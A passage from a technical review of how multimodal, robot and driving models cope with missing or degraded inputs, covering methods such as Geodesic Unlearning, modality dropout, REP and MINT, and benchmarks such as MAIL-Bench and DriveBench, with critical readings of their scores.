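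However, this correlation is with the total loss, which includes the effect of losing the information in the pictures. Where pictures are more useful, training should rotate the layers further, and the loss would be larger even if the rotation did no harm.

A second measurement was meant to show where the harm occurs. For each layer, the team computed the average features of the two classes, the vector d from one average to the other, and the midpoint c. For an example with features h and correct class y (+1 or −1), the margin is

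m = y × (h − c) · d / |d|

The distance m is positive if the example lies on the correct side. Sui and colleagues call −m the harm, and subtract the average harm of correctly answered examples from that of wrongly answered ones. In the cross-attention network, this difference was already 0.46 in the text features before any mixing, then 0.37 to 0.41 in the mixing layers, and 0.44 just before the final classifier. Distances in different layers aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't point to the mixing layers in particular, although Sui and colleagues conclude that the difference builds up where text and pictures mix. Some texts may be hard to classify from the start.

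### Rotating one layer back

The proposed remedy, Geodesic Unlearning, changes a single layer after training. Sui and colleagues choose the layer in which the angle and the harm are jointly largest and turn its eight strongest directions towards those of the text-only version:

W′ = R + UΣV(η)ᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the layer's eight strongest steps, and R contains the rest. Only V changes. η sets how far each direction turns, and at the chosen value of 0.75, every angle shrinks to a quarter of its original size. In the example above, 37° becomes about 9° and v becomes roughly (0.99, 0.16). The layer then outputs 0.99 without the picture and 1.15 with it, so the answer is "yes" both times.

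The table compares this with two alternatives, LoRA on the same layer, trained on examples without pictures, and joint training. In joint training, the network processes every example both with and without its picture from the start, and the error without the picture counts half as much. The SNLI-VE figures are F1 scores for the cross-attention network, and the A-OKVQA figures are percentages of correct answers.

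| Method | SNLI-VE, no picture | SNLI-VE, both | A-OKVQA, no picture | A-OKVQA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.4 | 86.6 | 38.9 | 50.8 |
| One layer rotated | 74.4 | 86.5 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| LoRA | 72.4 | 85.0 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Joint training | 79.9 | 85.7 | – | – |
| Text-only version | 81.9 | – | 47.2 | – |

On SNLI-VE, the rotation recovered about half of the learned dependence and barely lowered the score with pictures. That is impressive for a change to one layer, but it is the method's best result. On A-OKVQA, it lowered the score with pictures by more than it raised the score without them. On BLIP-2, the only VLM in the study, it raised the SNLI-VE score by 0.01 points, while joint training raised it by 4.4 points, out of a learned dependence of 6.9.

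The rotation also requires training a text-only version to rotate towards, and that version is usually better than the rotated network when the picture is missing. An engineer could switch to the text-only version instead, given enough memory for two networks and a way to detect that the picture is gone. The rotation doesn't save much computation either. For the cross-attention network, it took 36 minutes, including training the text-only version, compared with 43 minutes for joint training.

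### A driving network that loses its sensors

Montello and colleagues ran a version of this test with sensors. Their network, which has no language model, labels every pixel of a street scene (segmentation) and finds objects such as cars and pedestrians (detection). They trained it on colour images, event data and depth maps together, then replaced one or two of these inputs with black images. They also trained separate networks on most of the input combinations, which serve the same purpose as the text-only version.

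The segmentation score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, and the detection score is average precision. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Inputs received | Segmentation, trained on all three | Segmentation, trained on these inputs | Detection, trained on all three | Detection, trained on these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, events and depth | 66.2 | 66.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
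| Colour and events | 63.5 | 65.8 | 44.7 | 54.5 |
| Colour and depth | 63.3 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 48.1 |
| Events and depth | 38.0 | 57.7 | 20.1 | 42.3 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 64.3 | 30.4 | 46.8 |
| Events | 5.3 | 52.2 | 2.4 | 36.2 |

The network trained on all three inputs scores lower than the specialised one in every row where any input is missing. The second row is the clearest example. The depth maps come from pairs of colour images, so they add little that a good network couldn't work out from the cameras. A network trained without them detects objects almost as well (54.5 against 55.1), but when the network trained on all three inputs loses its depth maps, its detection score drops by ten points.

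With events alone, the same network barely works, although a specialised network can score 52.2 in segmentation from event data. One likely reason is that the network always had a colour image to rely on in the earlier, general stage of its training. The events-only row is also the most realistic test of a colour-camera failure, because the depth maps are computed from colour images and would disappear too. The fourth row could therefore hardly occur on a real vehicle.

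The black images probably account for some of these losses. To a network that has never trained with a missing sensor, an all-black event image indicates that nothing in the scene is moving, rather than that the sensor is missing. The team doesn't report repeated runs for this dataset either, so the gaps of one or two points in segmentation could be due to chance, but the gaps of 10 to 47 points are too large for that.

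The starting weights also make a large difference. When training started from ViT, a standard image encoder trained on ordinary photographs, the network with all three inputs scored 33.8 in segmentation, while one trained on colour alone scored 54.5. The additional sensors therefore lowered the score even while they were working, as in the mPnP-LLM experiment with cameras and LiDAR. When the three-input network lost events and depth, its score fell to 18.4. Starting from MultiMAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of several kinds of image, gave much better results. That network scored 63.9 with all three inputs and 54.2 with colour alone.

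### Hiding inputs, filling gaps and replaying features

The most direct remedy is modality dropout, which hides inputs at random during training. Robot developers also use it to prepare for a lost camera. Joint training is a systematic form of modality dropout, since it includes training without the picture on every example. Random hiding provides less training on the harder cases. If each of three inputs is hidden with a probability of 20%, all three are present in 51% of the examples, but any particular input appears alone in only about 3%. With six cameras, there are 63 combinations of at least one working camera, and most would rarely occur in training.

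In *MissMAC-Bench*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that hiding inputs wastes training data and can make training unstable. They also point out that many researchers hide inputs at the same rate in training and testing, which makes their methods look better than they would be under unknown conditions. Their benchmark therefore provides no advance information about what will be missing. This is sensible for comparing methods but too strict as advice for a carmaker, who knows that a camera can fail and has no reason not to train the model for it.

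Another group of methods freezes a trained model and trains only a set of added tokens, called prompts, that stand in for the missing input. These are lists of numbers that the model processes along with the real features. They can signal that a picture is missing, but they can't recover what was in it. MAP, a method from 2023, uses separate prompts for each pattern of missing inputs. DCP, from 2024, computes its prompts partly from the remaining inputs, so they can differ from one example to the next.

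Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer Replay Enhances the Robustness of Multimodal Learning Under Missing-Modality*, add a memory of early features. Their argument is that details fade as features pass through the layers of a network. This matters little if another input supplies the same details, but more if that input is missing. Their method, REP, keeps a running average F for each input:

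F(k) = α × G(features at layer k) + (1 − α) × F(k − 1)

G is a small trained network, and α is a trained number. If α were 0.3, the memory's starting content would still have a weight of 0.7⁵, or 17%, after five layers. A second memory collects what the inputs have in common. Before each layer, the model multiplies each memory by its own trained weight and adds both to its current features.

On Food-101, where the model names a dish from a photograph and a text, the team removed the text from 70% of the examples in both training and testing. CLIP got 70.4% right, DCP 78.9% and REP 80.4%. In a test that added the parts of REP one by one, replay contributed 3.6 points, and the rest came from how the memories are set up. REP had the best score in 25 of 27 settings across three datasets.

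These scores overstate how well all of the methods work without text, since 30% of the test examples still had it. When Zhu and colleagues trained REP on complete pairs and then removed the text from every test example, accuracy was 72%, compared with about 90% for complete pairs. They didn't train a model on photographs alone for comparison, so their results don't show how much of this 18-point loss comes from learned dependence on the text.

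### A simple baseline that is hard to beat

Dozens of such methods now exist, and nearly every paper reports that its own is the best. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 methods for combining inputs and tested them under the same conditions on nine datasets, most of them medical records or videos of people speaking. They compared these methods with a plain design in which each input has an encoder and a small projection, and a transformer combines the results. If an input is missing, the transformer ignores that input's tokens, which is also the safest way to disconnect a sensor from mPnP-LLM.

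None of the 19 methods reliably beat this baseline. The best had a 30% probability of being more than one percentage point better and a 67% probability of being practically equal. It also isn't clear that combining inputs helped, because the baseline had a 53% probability of being more than a point better than the best single input and a 41% probability of being more than a point worse.

Rheude and colleagues attribute many published gains to poor testing. None of the papers they surveyed tuned all the competing methods or tested for statistical significance. One method did well on a dataset of actors expressing emotions, partly because the same actors appeared in the training and test sets. It no longer beat the baseline with different actors in each set and proper tuning.

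The evidence is thinner for missing inputs. Only three of the methods are specialised for them, and the team tested these on a single dataset of blood tests, X-rays and heart recordings. All three did about as well as the baseline at every rate of missing data. But no method does well on this task. The baseline scored 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so a better method would be hard to detect. Tuning also started from settings that suited the baseline, and the study excludes vision-language models and methods that rely on further pretraining. The study doesn't refute REP, which the team didn't test. It does mean that the more complicated methods need evidence that they improve on the baseline, especially as one of them, IMDer, took 14 times as long to train.

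Lin and colleagues compared 27 methods for recognising sentiment and emotion in videos and got a somewhat different result. When inputs went missing at random, methods that generate the missing data or adapt the model to its absence scored better and more consistently than methods that only mask inputs at random in training. Lin and colleagues repeated each test with ten random seeds but didn't include a tuned baseline like that of Rheude and colleagues, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

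### Larger text encoders

A larger text encoder can lower a multimodal model's score when text is missing. Lin and colleagues replaced text encoders of about 100 million parameters with one of 434 million. On CMU-MOSI, a set of 2,199 clips from film reviews, the score of a method called MMIN rose from 85.0 to 88.4 when only text remained, but fell from 52.3 to 40.5 when only sound and picture remained. Most of the other methods also scored lower without text when they had the larger encoder, though one, EUAR, improved from 25.7 to 49.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that a stronger text encoder makes a model rely even more on text and learn less from its other inputs.

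The fall from 52 to 40 would be another case of learned dependence, but the evidence is weak. Scores of around 50 or lower are no better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative, so the fall may only mean that the model guesses differently. On the much larger CMU-MOSEI dataset, MMIN's score without text rose slightly with the larger encoder, from 71.0 to 72.4. Also, a better text encoder can hardly help when the text is missing.

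By 2026 standards, 434 million parameters is also tiny, and Lin and colleagues tested no multimodal model that writes its own answers. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Qwen than for LLaVA-1.5, which is some reason to expect less dependence in current models, but this compares two model families rather than two sizes of the same one.

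## Robots that lose a camera in the middle of a task

A robot arm that loses a camera may already be holding a cup or have a drawer half open. Each movement changes the scene it has to deal with next, so errors can build up in a way they can't when a model answers separate questions about pictures. *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MAIL-Bench, that measures this by switching off a simulated robot's cameras partway through a task. It also presents MINT, a method that trains the robot's model to work without some of its cameras and briefly replaces a lost view with a predicted one.

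### Switching cameras off partway through a kitchen task

MAIL-Bench takes its 18 tasks from a kitchen simulator that Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboCasa365*. Each task needs a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap, and comes in 50 fixed scenes, for a total of 900. The robot has a wrist camera that moves with the gripper, and two third-person cameras on its base that show more of the arm and the kitchen.

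Jiang and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Each model first tries every scene with all its cameras. If it succeeds, the simulator repeats the run from the same starting state and with the same random seed, but switches cameras off after 30, 45 or 60% of the time the first run took. If opening a drawer took 20 seconds, for example, the cameras go off after 6, 9 or 12 seconds. They stay off until the end of the run, and the benchmark doesn't send black or old images in their place. At each of the three times, it tests the loss of the wrist camera, of both third-person cameras and of all three, so each solved scene leads to nine further runs. Even with no cameras, the model receives its instruction and proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position.

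Only scenes that the model solved with all its cameras count, because a failure in any other scene can't be attributed to the missing camera. The timing of the loss depends on the model's own speed, because a loss at a fixed 10 seconds might come when a fast model has almost finished the task and a slow one has barely begun.

π0.5 solved 362 scenes with all its cameras and GR00T N1.5 solved 405. The table shows how many of these successes remained.

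| Cameras lost | Model | Lost at 30% | Lost at 45% | Lost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | π0.5 | 73 (20%) | 83 (23%) | 124 (34%) |
| Wrist | GR00T N1.5 | 84 (21%) | 136 (34%) | 173 (43%) |
| Both third-person | π0.5 | 142 (39%) | 158 (44%) | 199 (55%) |
| Both third-person | GR00T N1.5 | 102 (25%) | 124 (31%) | 186 (46%) |
| All | π0.5 | 15 (4%) | 24 (7%) | 59 (16%) |
| All | GR00T N1.5 | 23 (6%) | 36 (9%) | 56 (14%) |

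Losing a camera late does less harm because less of the task remains, but the models still usually fail. For π0.5, losing the single wrist camera is clearly worse than losing both of the other cameras. For GR00T N1.5, the difference is small, and at 45% losing the other two is worse.

Losing the cameras may not cause every failure. When they go off, the benchmark also discards the model's planned movements and makes it plan again. Some of the original successes were probably lucky, so replanning alone could turn a few of them into failures. A control run that replans with all the cameras on would show how many.

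### Why the wrist camera can matter more than both others

The effect on π0.5 varied widely between tasks. When the loss came at the 30% point, the model still turned on the tap without the third-person cameras in all 30 scenes it could solve with every camera, but in none without the wrist camera. For opening a drawer, the figures were 17 of 28 and none. These two tasks account for 47 scenes of the 69-scene difference between the two kinds of loss. Closing the fridge showed the opposite pattern, with the model succeeding in 2 of 23 scenes without the third-person cameras and 16 without the wrist camera. This is probably because the gripper has to meet a tap or a drawer handle precisely, while a fridge door is a large target that a close-up view shows only in part.

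Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested which part of the picture matters. They ran π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, the simulated tasks also used to test Event-VLA, and hid the objects from one camera at a time. When the wrist camera couldn't see the objects, the models succeeded in 0 to 2.7% of trials, although the other camera still showed everything. When the other camera couldn't see them, the models succeeded in 36 to 83%. Proprioception, which includes the robot's joint angles, shows where the gripper is but not how far it is from an object. It made up for part of the loss when the team hid the robot itself, but not when they hid the objects from the wrist camera.

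Most other models also do better with the wrist camera than with the third-person camera. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports that the robot model Cosmos Policy still solved about two thirds of its tasks without the third-person view but failed without the wrist view. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 43.3% of trials with only the wrist view and in 2.2% with only the third-person view, and four of the other five models also did better with the wrist view. The exception was LaWAM, which succeeded in 0.9% of trials with the wrist view and 35.0% with the third-person view. Since LaWAM was tested on the same tasks, the tasks alone can't explain why most models depend on the wrist camera.

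A working wrist camera isn't always enough. On Suh and colleagues' real WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials with the outside camera blacked out, and in none with the wrist camera blacked out. But on the real Franka arm in *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 failed in 19 of 20 trials with the outside camera blacked out. The robots and tasks were different, and each task had only ten trials, but the results differ too much to support a general rule.

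Much of the damage seems to come from learned dependence on the camera rather than lost information. Suh and colleagues trained another version of π0.5 with the outside camera's picture blacked out in 20% of the examples. Its success rate with that camera black was 94.7%, compared with 22.0% after ordinary training and about 95% with both cameras working, so the remaining inputs must have been enough for nearly all of these tasks. LIBERO's familiar layouts may explain part of this result. When the *LIBERO-VPro* team put a different object in the target's usual place, success fell to between 4 and 22% for the five models whose scores are clearest, so the models must have partly memorized where objects are.

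Indirect evidence suggests that losing a wrist camera after training lowers a robot's success far more than retraining without one. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) found that masking the wrist camera after training lowered success by 56 percentage points. In *TAVIS* (2026), retraining a small model without wrist cameras changed its success rate from 47.9% to 49.0% with a movable head camera, and from 33.3% to 19.8% with a fixed one. The tasks in the two papers differ too much for a direct comparison.

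### A score that can favour the weaker model

MAIL-Bench combines its results into one score per task:

S = (H + M₁ + M₂ + … + M₉) / 10

H is the share of the 50 scenes that the model solves with all its cameras. Each M is the share of those successes that remain under one of the nine kinds of loss. The final score is the average over the 18 tasks, and a task that the model never solves counts as zero.

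H makes up only a tenth of the score, so a model that completes far fewer tasks can score much higher. Suppose one model solves a single scene out of 50 and still solves it after every kind of loss. Its score is (0.02 + 9) / 10 = 0.902. Another model solves all 50 scenes and still solves half of them after each kind of loss, so it scores (1 + 4.5) / 10 = 0.55. After a camera loss, the first model completes the task in one scene and the second in 25.

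With all its cameras, π0.5 closed the toaster oven in 2 of 50 scenes and got a task score of 0.554. After MINT training, it succeeded in 9 scenes but its score fell to 0.251, even though it solved at least as many scenes as before in all nine conditions and more in seven of them. The scoring also inflates MINT's result on three other tasks. The original π0.5 never solved them, and the trained version solved them five times in total, which raised each task's score from 0 to about 0.10. Those five successes add 0.017 to the final score, and the toaster oven subtracts almost exactly the same amount, so the two distortions happen to cancel.

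Dividing by all 50 scenes in every condition would avoid the problem. The two imaginary models would then score 0.02 and 0.55. Among the real models, π0.5 leads GR00T N1.5 by 0.257 to 0.246 on the official score but trails by 0.138 to 0.147 on this simple count, though both gaps are small. However, the simple count mixes skill with robustness, which Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep apart. Reporting H and the average M separately would be clearer.

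### Training for the loss, then predicting the view

MINT begins with a form of modality dropout. Jiang and colleagues trained each model for another 30,000 steps, with all cameras in 60% of the examples, no wrist camera in 17%, no third-person cameras in 17% and no vision at all in 6%. In most of the examples with a missing camera, the camera failed between 30% and 70% of the way through the task and stayed off. In the rest, it dropped out only for short periods.

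The model receives a flag for each missing camera, and the software adds minus infinity to the attention scores of that camera's tokens. Unlike setting α to zero in mPnP-LLM, this masking prevents the missing camera's tokens from taking attention away from the other inputs.

When a camera fails, MINT tries to fill in the missing view. If the wrist camera or all the cameras are lost, it uses optical flow to estimate how far each part of the picture moved between the last two frames, then continues that motion. If a cup moved four pixels to the left between those frames, the first predicted frame shows it four pixels further left than in the last real frame, and the second shows it eight pixels further left. This works for a short time because most of the change in a wrist view comes from the camera's own motion.

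Optical flow is less suitable for the third-person views, where the arm and the objects move separately. For these views, MINT uses a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot carried out a given series of movements. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) developed this model, PersistWorld, in *Persistent Robot World Models*. It generates two third-person views and a wrist view together.

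World models use each prediction as part of the input for the next, so errors carry forward. During normal training they continue real video and don't learn to handle their own errors. Bardhan and colleagues show a bowl turning into a shapeless blob within seconds. To reduce this, they had PersistWorld generate up to nine clips in a row and produce 16 possible continuations, and trained it towards those closest to the real recording. The problem remains serious for a robot that relies on such predictions throughout a task. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the model LingBot-VA solved 97.0% of tasks with real pictures but 53.8% when it received only its own predictions after the first picture. On the longest tasks, its success rate fell from 98% to 22%.

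MINT therefore keeps a prediction only as long as it passes a series of checks.

| Predicted view | What MINT checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist, by optical flow | Confidence in the shifted picture | At least 0.05 |
| Wrist, by optical flow | Robot's movement since the loss | 15 cm, or a turn of about 40° |
| Third-person, by world model | Difference between the predicted and real wrist views | At most 0.20 |
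| Third-person, by world model | Change in the picture | At most 0.35, and at least 0.002 while the robot moves |
| Third-person, by world model | Share of inputs unlike the training data | At most 0.35 |
| Third-person, by world model | Time since the loss | 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds |

When the real wrist camera still works, MINT can compare its view with the predicted one. If they disagree, the third-person views from the same world model are probably wrong as well. Those views may be wrong even if the wrist views match, because the world model could be correct around the gripper and still misplace an object elsewhere on the counter.

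If any check fails, MINT withdraws the prediction for the rest of the task and marks the camera as missing again. The model then continues as it learned to in training. Withdrawing the prediction permanently is sensible for the world model, since a later picture that looks fine may still build on an earlier mistake.

The time limit seems to stop most of the world model's predictions. The model can generate at most eight blocks of pictures, and it generated an average of 7.35 for GR00T N1.5 and 7.72 for π0.5. None of the comparisons includes a version of MINT without its checks, so it is unclear how much the checks help.

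### How much comes from training and how much from prediction

Jiang and colleagues tested different versions of MINT on GR00T N1.5 to separate the effects of MINT's parts. The table gives each version's success rate with all cameras, the share of successes it kept when the camera loss came at 30%, and its overall score. These shares are averaged over tasks, so they differ somewhat from the earlier ones, which were calculated over all solved scenes.

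| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All cameras | No wrist camera | No third-person cameras | No vision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 4.8% | 0.246 |
| Extra training with all cameras, plus prediction | 53.2% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 7.9% | 0.351 |
| Training with missing cameras, no prediction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.438 |
| MINT (missing cameras and prediction) | 54.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 14.7% | 0.462 |

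The only difference between MINT and the version in the second row is that MINT was trained with missing cameras, which raised the score by 0.111. Prediction raised the score by 0.024 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.044). More than three quarters of that gain came from runs in which the third-person cameras failed at 30 or 45%. When those cameras failed at 60%, the version without prediction kept 60.5% of its successes and MINT kept 59.1%.

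The other 0.105 of the total gain is harder to attribute because the original model and the version in the second row differ in the amount of training, the use of prediction, and how often the model plans its movements. Success with all cameras rose from 45.0% to 53.2%, which prediction can't explain because it is inactive when no camera is missing. Nearly half of MINT's advantage over the original may therefore have little to do with missing cameras. Testing a version with the extra training but no prediction would have helped separate the effects of the two.

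There are no such controls for π0.5, whose score rose from 0.257 to 0.349. MINT didn't help π0.5 when the wrist camera was lost early, with the model solving 65 scenes with MINT and 73 without it. When the camera was lost 60% of the way through the task, π0.5 solved 191 scenes with MINT and 124 without it.

These tests also suit MINT rather well because it trained with the same groups of cameras missing, and mostly lost them in the same part of the task. Lin and colleagues raised this objection to many methods for missing inputs. A harder test would remove a camera at the very start, or remove only one of the two third-person cameras.

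Each prediction by the world model also takes about 100 trillion operations, compared with 2.5 trillion for one decision by GR00T N1.5, and needs 9.2 GiB of graphics memory. Because the gain is only 0.024, most developers would probably do the training and leave out the world model.

Jiang and colleagues also tried MINT on a real robot, the AgiBot G2, after training GR00T N1.5 on 203 successful demonstrations. The four tasks were putting a cube in a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl, placing a cup on a plate and stacking cups. MINT did better than the unmodified model in every condition with missing cameras, and no worse when all cameras were available. In one recorded run, the third-person camera shut off at step 50 and the robot still picked up the cube, put it in the drawer and closed it. But there were only ten trials per task and condition, so a difference between five and eight successes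 could easily be due to chance.

### Hiding the input that gets the most attention

MINT hides cameras at rates that its developers chose in advance. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, let the model's own attention decide what to hide. Their two-armed robot receives pictures from three cameras, a written instruction, and the electric currents in its motors, which rise when an arm pushes against something. At each training step, the software measures the share of attention that each kind of input gets:

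p(input) = attention on that input's tokens / attention on all tokens

In the next step, it hides the input with the largest share in up to 60% of the examples. A second term in the training objective rewards an even distribution:

training loss = error in the movements − 0.001 × H(p)

The entropy of the three shares, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is largest when each share is one third. Hiding starts gradually and stops before training ends, so the model finishes on complete inputs.

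The tests covered six tasks, including closing a zipper, folding a towel and pulling out a plug, with five trials of each. The team imitated brief camera failures by masking all three cameras at a random 10% of the moments when the model planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with brief vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted modality dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
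| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The gap between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be luck, and an ordinary model fails even when it lacks vision only a tenth of the time. Sudden jumps in the robot's movements may explain these failures. When a plan made without vision arrived, the ordinary model's commands jumped about three times as far as usual, and one such jump can make the robot lose hold of a zipper. The jumps were smaller with targeted dropout.

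Results for single tasks vary widely. The model trained with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, even with all its inputs, while the ordinary model did so in three of five trials. It pulled out the plug more often when it lost vision than when it didn't, which must be chance.

Choosing the right input to hide probably did not make the difference, because the version with random dropout also lacked the entropy term, as Shikada and colleagues point out. Before any hiding began, that term alone had brought the shares of attention to 29% for language, 37% for vision and 34% for the motor currents, and they were the same at the end of training. With random dropout, vision ended at 95%. Attention is also an imperfect measure of how much the model depends on an input, since a token can receive attention and contribute almost nothing. In this model, the language tokens also carry visual information,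 because an earlier network mixes the two.

There is also some evidence against always hiding the dominant input. *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) recommends hiding both wrist cameras together and never the head camera. Hiding the head camera instead gave much worse results, apparently because that camera gives the model a stable overall view.

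Shikada and colleagues did not test a lasting loss, so their results can't be compared with those on MAIL-Bench. If a failure is over by the next plan, the robot could also stop and wait for a picture. That would probably work for folding a towel, but not for catching a falling bottle.

### Repeating a stored demonstration

Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, present RL4IL, a method that handles a failed camera without retraining. It keeps a library of demonstrations and describes each with three lists of 512 numbers, one each for the outside camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. If the wrist camera is missing, RL4IL finds demonstrations that resemble the current scene in the other two inputs and blends their wrist-camera features into a substitute. It then uses the completed description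 to select the most suitable demonstration, and the robot repeats the movements recorded in it.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks with one camera missing, RL4IL succeeded in 44 to 73% of trials, while the best competing method reached at most 29.5%. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia don't give RL4IL's success rate with both cameras, so their results don't show how much losing one lowers it. The competing methods were also weak, with several at or near zero. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the three sets, RL4IL reached 54% without the outside camera. A version of π0.5 that Suh and colleagues trained with black images reached 94.7% there, although the number of trials and the time limits differed.

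Neither RL4IL nor MINT needs retraining when a camera fails, but RL4IL has to train a separate search network for each camera beforehand.

The cameras in these tests were missing from the start. Losing one partway through a task would make no difference to RL4IL, because the robot doesn't use its cameras after it starts moving. For the same reason, it can't react if the cup slips or someone moves the bowl. That would hardly be acceptable in a real kitchen, though it may be in LIBERO, where the objects start in nearly the same places each time.

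### What the robot does when it fails

A robot that stops and one that sweeps the dishes off the counter both count as failures in a success rate. Suh and colleagues compared a black picture with a frozen one, which repeats the last frame before the fault. With the wrist camera faulty from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of trials with black pictures and in none with frozen ones. The difference in physical behavior was larger. The arm pushed other objects out of place in 5.3% of trials with black pictures and in 42.7% with frozen ones. GR00T N1.7 exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of trials with black pictures and in 82.0% with frozen ones.

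A frozen picture causes little trouble at first, because it is still nearly correct. Later, it may show the gripper some distance from an object that the gripper has already reached, so the model presumably keeps pushing. Black pictures tend to make the robot move less. They are more dangerous once the robot is holding something, especially if the model doesn't receive proprioception. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, models without proprioception dropped the object in 29 to 43% of trials, compared with 4 to 7% for models with it.

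A remedy can raise the success rate and still make the robot less safe. When the outside camera's image was black, Suh and colleagues replaced its features with the average features of normal training pictures, which requires no training. π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of trials in which the robot moved other objects doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. The average features probably made the robot move as decisively as usual, although they contained nothing about the current scene. In the real test with the outside camera black, the arm touched something other than its target even in two of the nine trials counted as successes.

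## Driving models shown black or degraded images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested language models on DriveBench, a set of driving questions that they asked with normal, degraded and black images. Several models kept almost the same score when every camera image was black, partly because a model can answer many of the questions correctly without seeing the road.

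### Seventeen versions of each scene

DriveBench uses 200 moments from nuScenes, each with six camera pictures, and 1,261 questions based on an older collection, DriveLM. The questions cover four tasks: perception (what is in the scene and how it is moving), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the vehicle should do) and behaviour (how the vehicle will steer and how fast it will go).

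Software then makes 15 degraded copies of every picture. Five imitate weather and light (excess brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain), and two imitate water or an obstacle on the lens. The others imitate a dead camera, lost frames, distorted colour saturation, two kinds of blur, and three kinds of data error such as heavy video compression. The dark version is fairly realistic because it adds sensor noise as well as lowering the brightness. The original pictures and completely black ones bring the total to 17 settings.

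The 12 models include GPT-4o, open models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and two models that their developers fine-tuned for driving. All are old by late-2026 standards, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The weaknesses of the questions still matter because later tests build on the same data.

### Accuracy with black images

The table gives the multiple-choice accuracy of the seven models that Xie and colleagues list. Each of the two tasks has 200 questions. People answered the questions for only 15 of the 200 moments.

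| | Perception, normal | Perception, black | Behaviour, normal | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
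| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-4o answered one more perception question correctly with black images than with normal ones. Four of the seven models lost at most 2.5 points on perception, which is less than the standard error of about 3.5 points for a single score. The behaviour scores are less informative because most models scored close to chance even with normal images and had little accuracy to lose.

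Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B had the largest drops in perception scores with black images, but they may have behaved the most sensibly. They scored well below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because they often declined to choose an answer, which counts as wrong. In one published example, though, Qwen2-VL-72B received a black image and answered that a car was going ahead because it showed no sign of turning.

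### How a model can score without looking

The vehicle was going straight in about 79% of DriveLM's behaviour questions, and "going ahead" also dominates the perception answers. To show how a model can exploit this imbalance, Xie and colleagues tested the model that DriveLM's developers had trained on these data. They apparently used the original, unbalanced questions for the test.

| Input | Perception | Behaviour |
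|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Black images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| Image features set to zero | 90.7% | 35.9% |

The model still got nine out of ten perception questions right when its image features were set to zero. Black images lowered its score much more, presumably because they still produce features, which can change the model's usual answer. Testing only black images would have underestimated how well the model does without visual information.

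The behaviour column shows that an imbalance in the answers doesn't always help a model without images. A behaviour answer has to give the speed as well as the direction, so a model that always chooses "straight" can still be wrong. The imbalance in the perception answers did more to hide the loss of the images than the imbalance behind the 79% figure.

Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to even out the answers, but "going ahead" is still correct for half of the perception questions. A model that always gives this answer scores 50%, which is a better baseline than the 33% from guessing. LLaVA-1.5 gave this answer every time and scored 50% with every kind of image. Judged only by change in accuracy, it would be perfectly robust and would look better than a model that fell from 90% in clear weather to 70% in fog, although the second model would be far more useful in both conditions.

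GPT-4o scored 59.5% without any visual information, getting 19 more questions right than it would have by always answering "going ahead". It must have used clues in the text. The questions name a camera and give the object's coordinates, for example (480, 520) in the front view. An object near the middle of the front view is probably a car in the same lane, and such cars usually go straight, while other positions make a turn more likely.

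To remove this clue, Xie and colleagues marked the object with a red box in the image instead of giving its coordinates. With black images, which also hide the box, Qwen2-VL-7B always answered "going ahead" and scored 50.0%. It scored 56.5% on black images when it had the coordinates. With normal images and the box, it scored 56.0%. Replacing black images with normal ones therefore raised the score by 6 points with the box, but by only 2.5 points with the coordinates.

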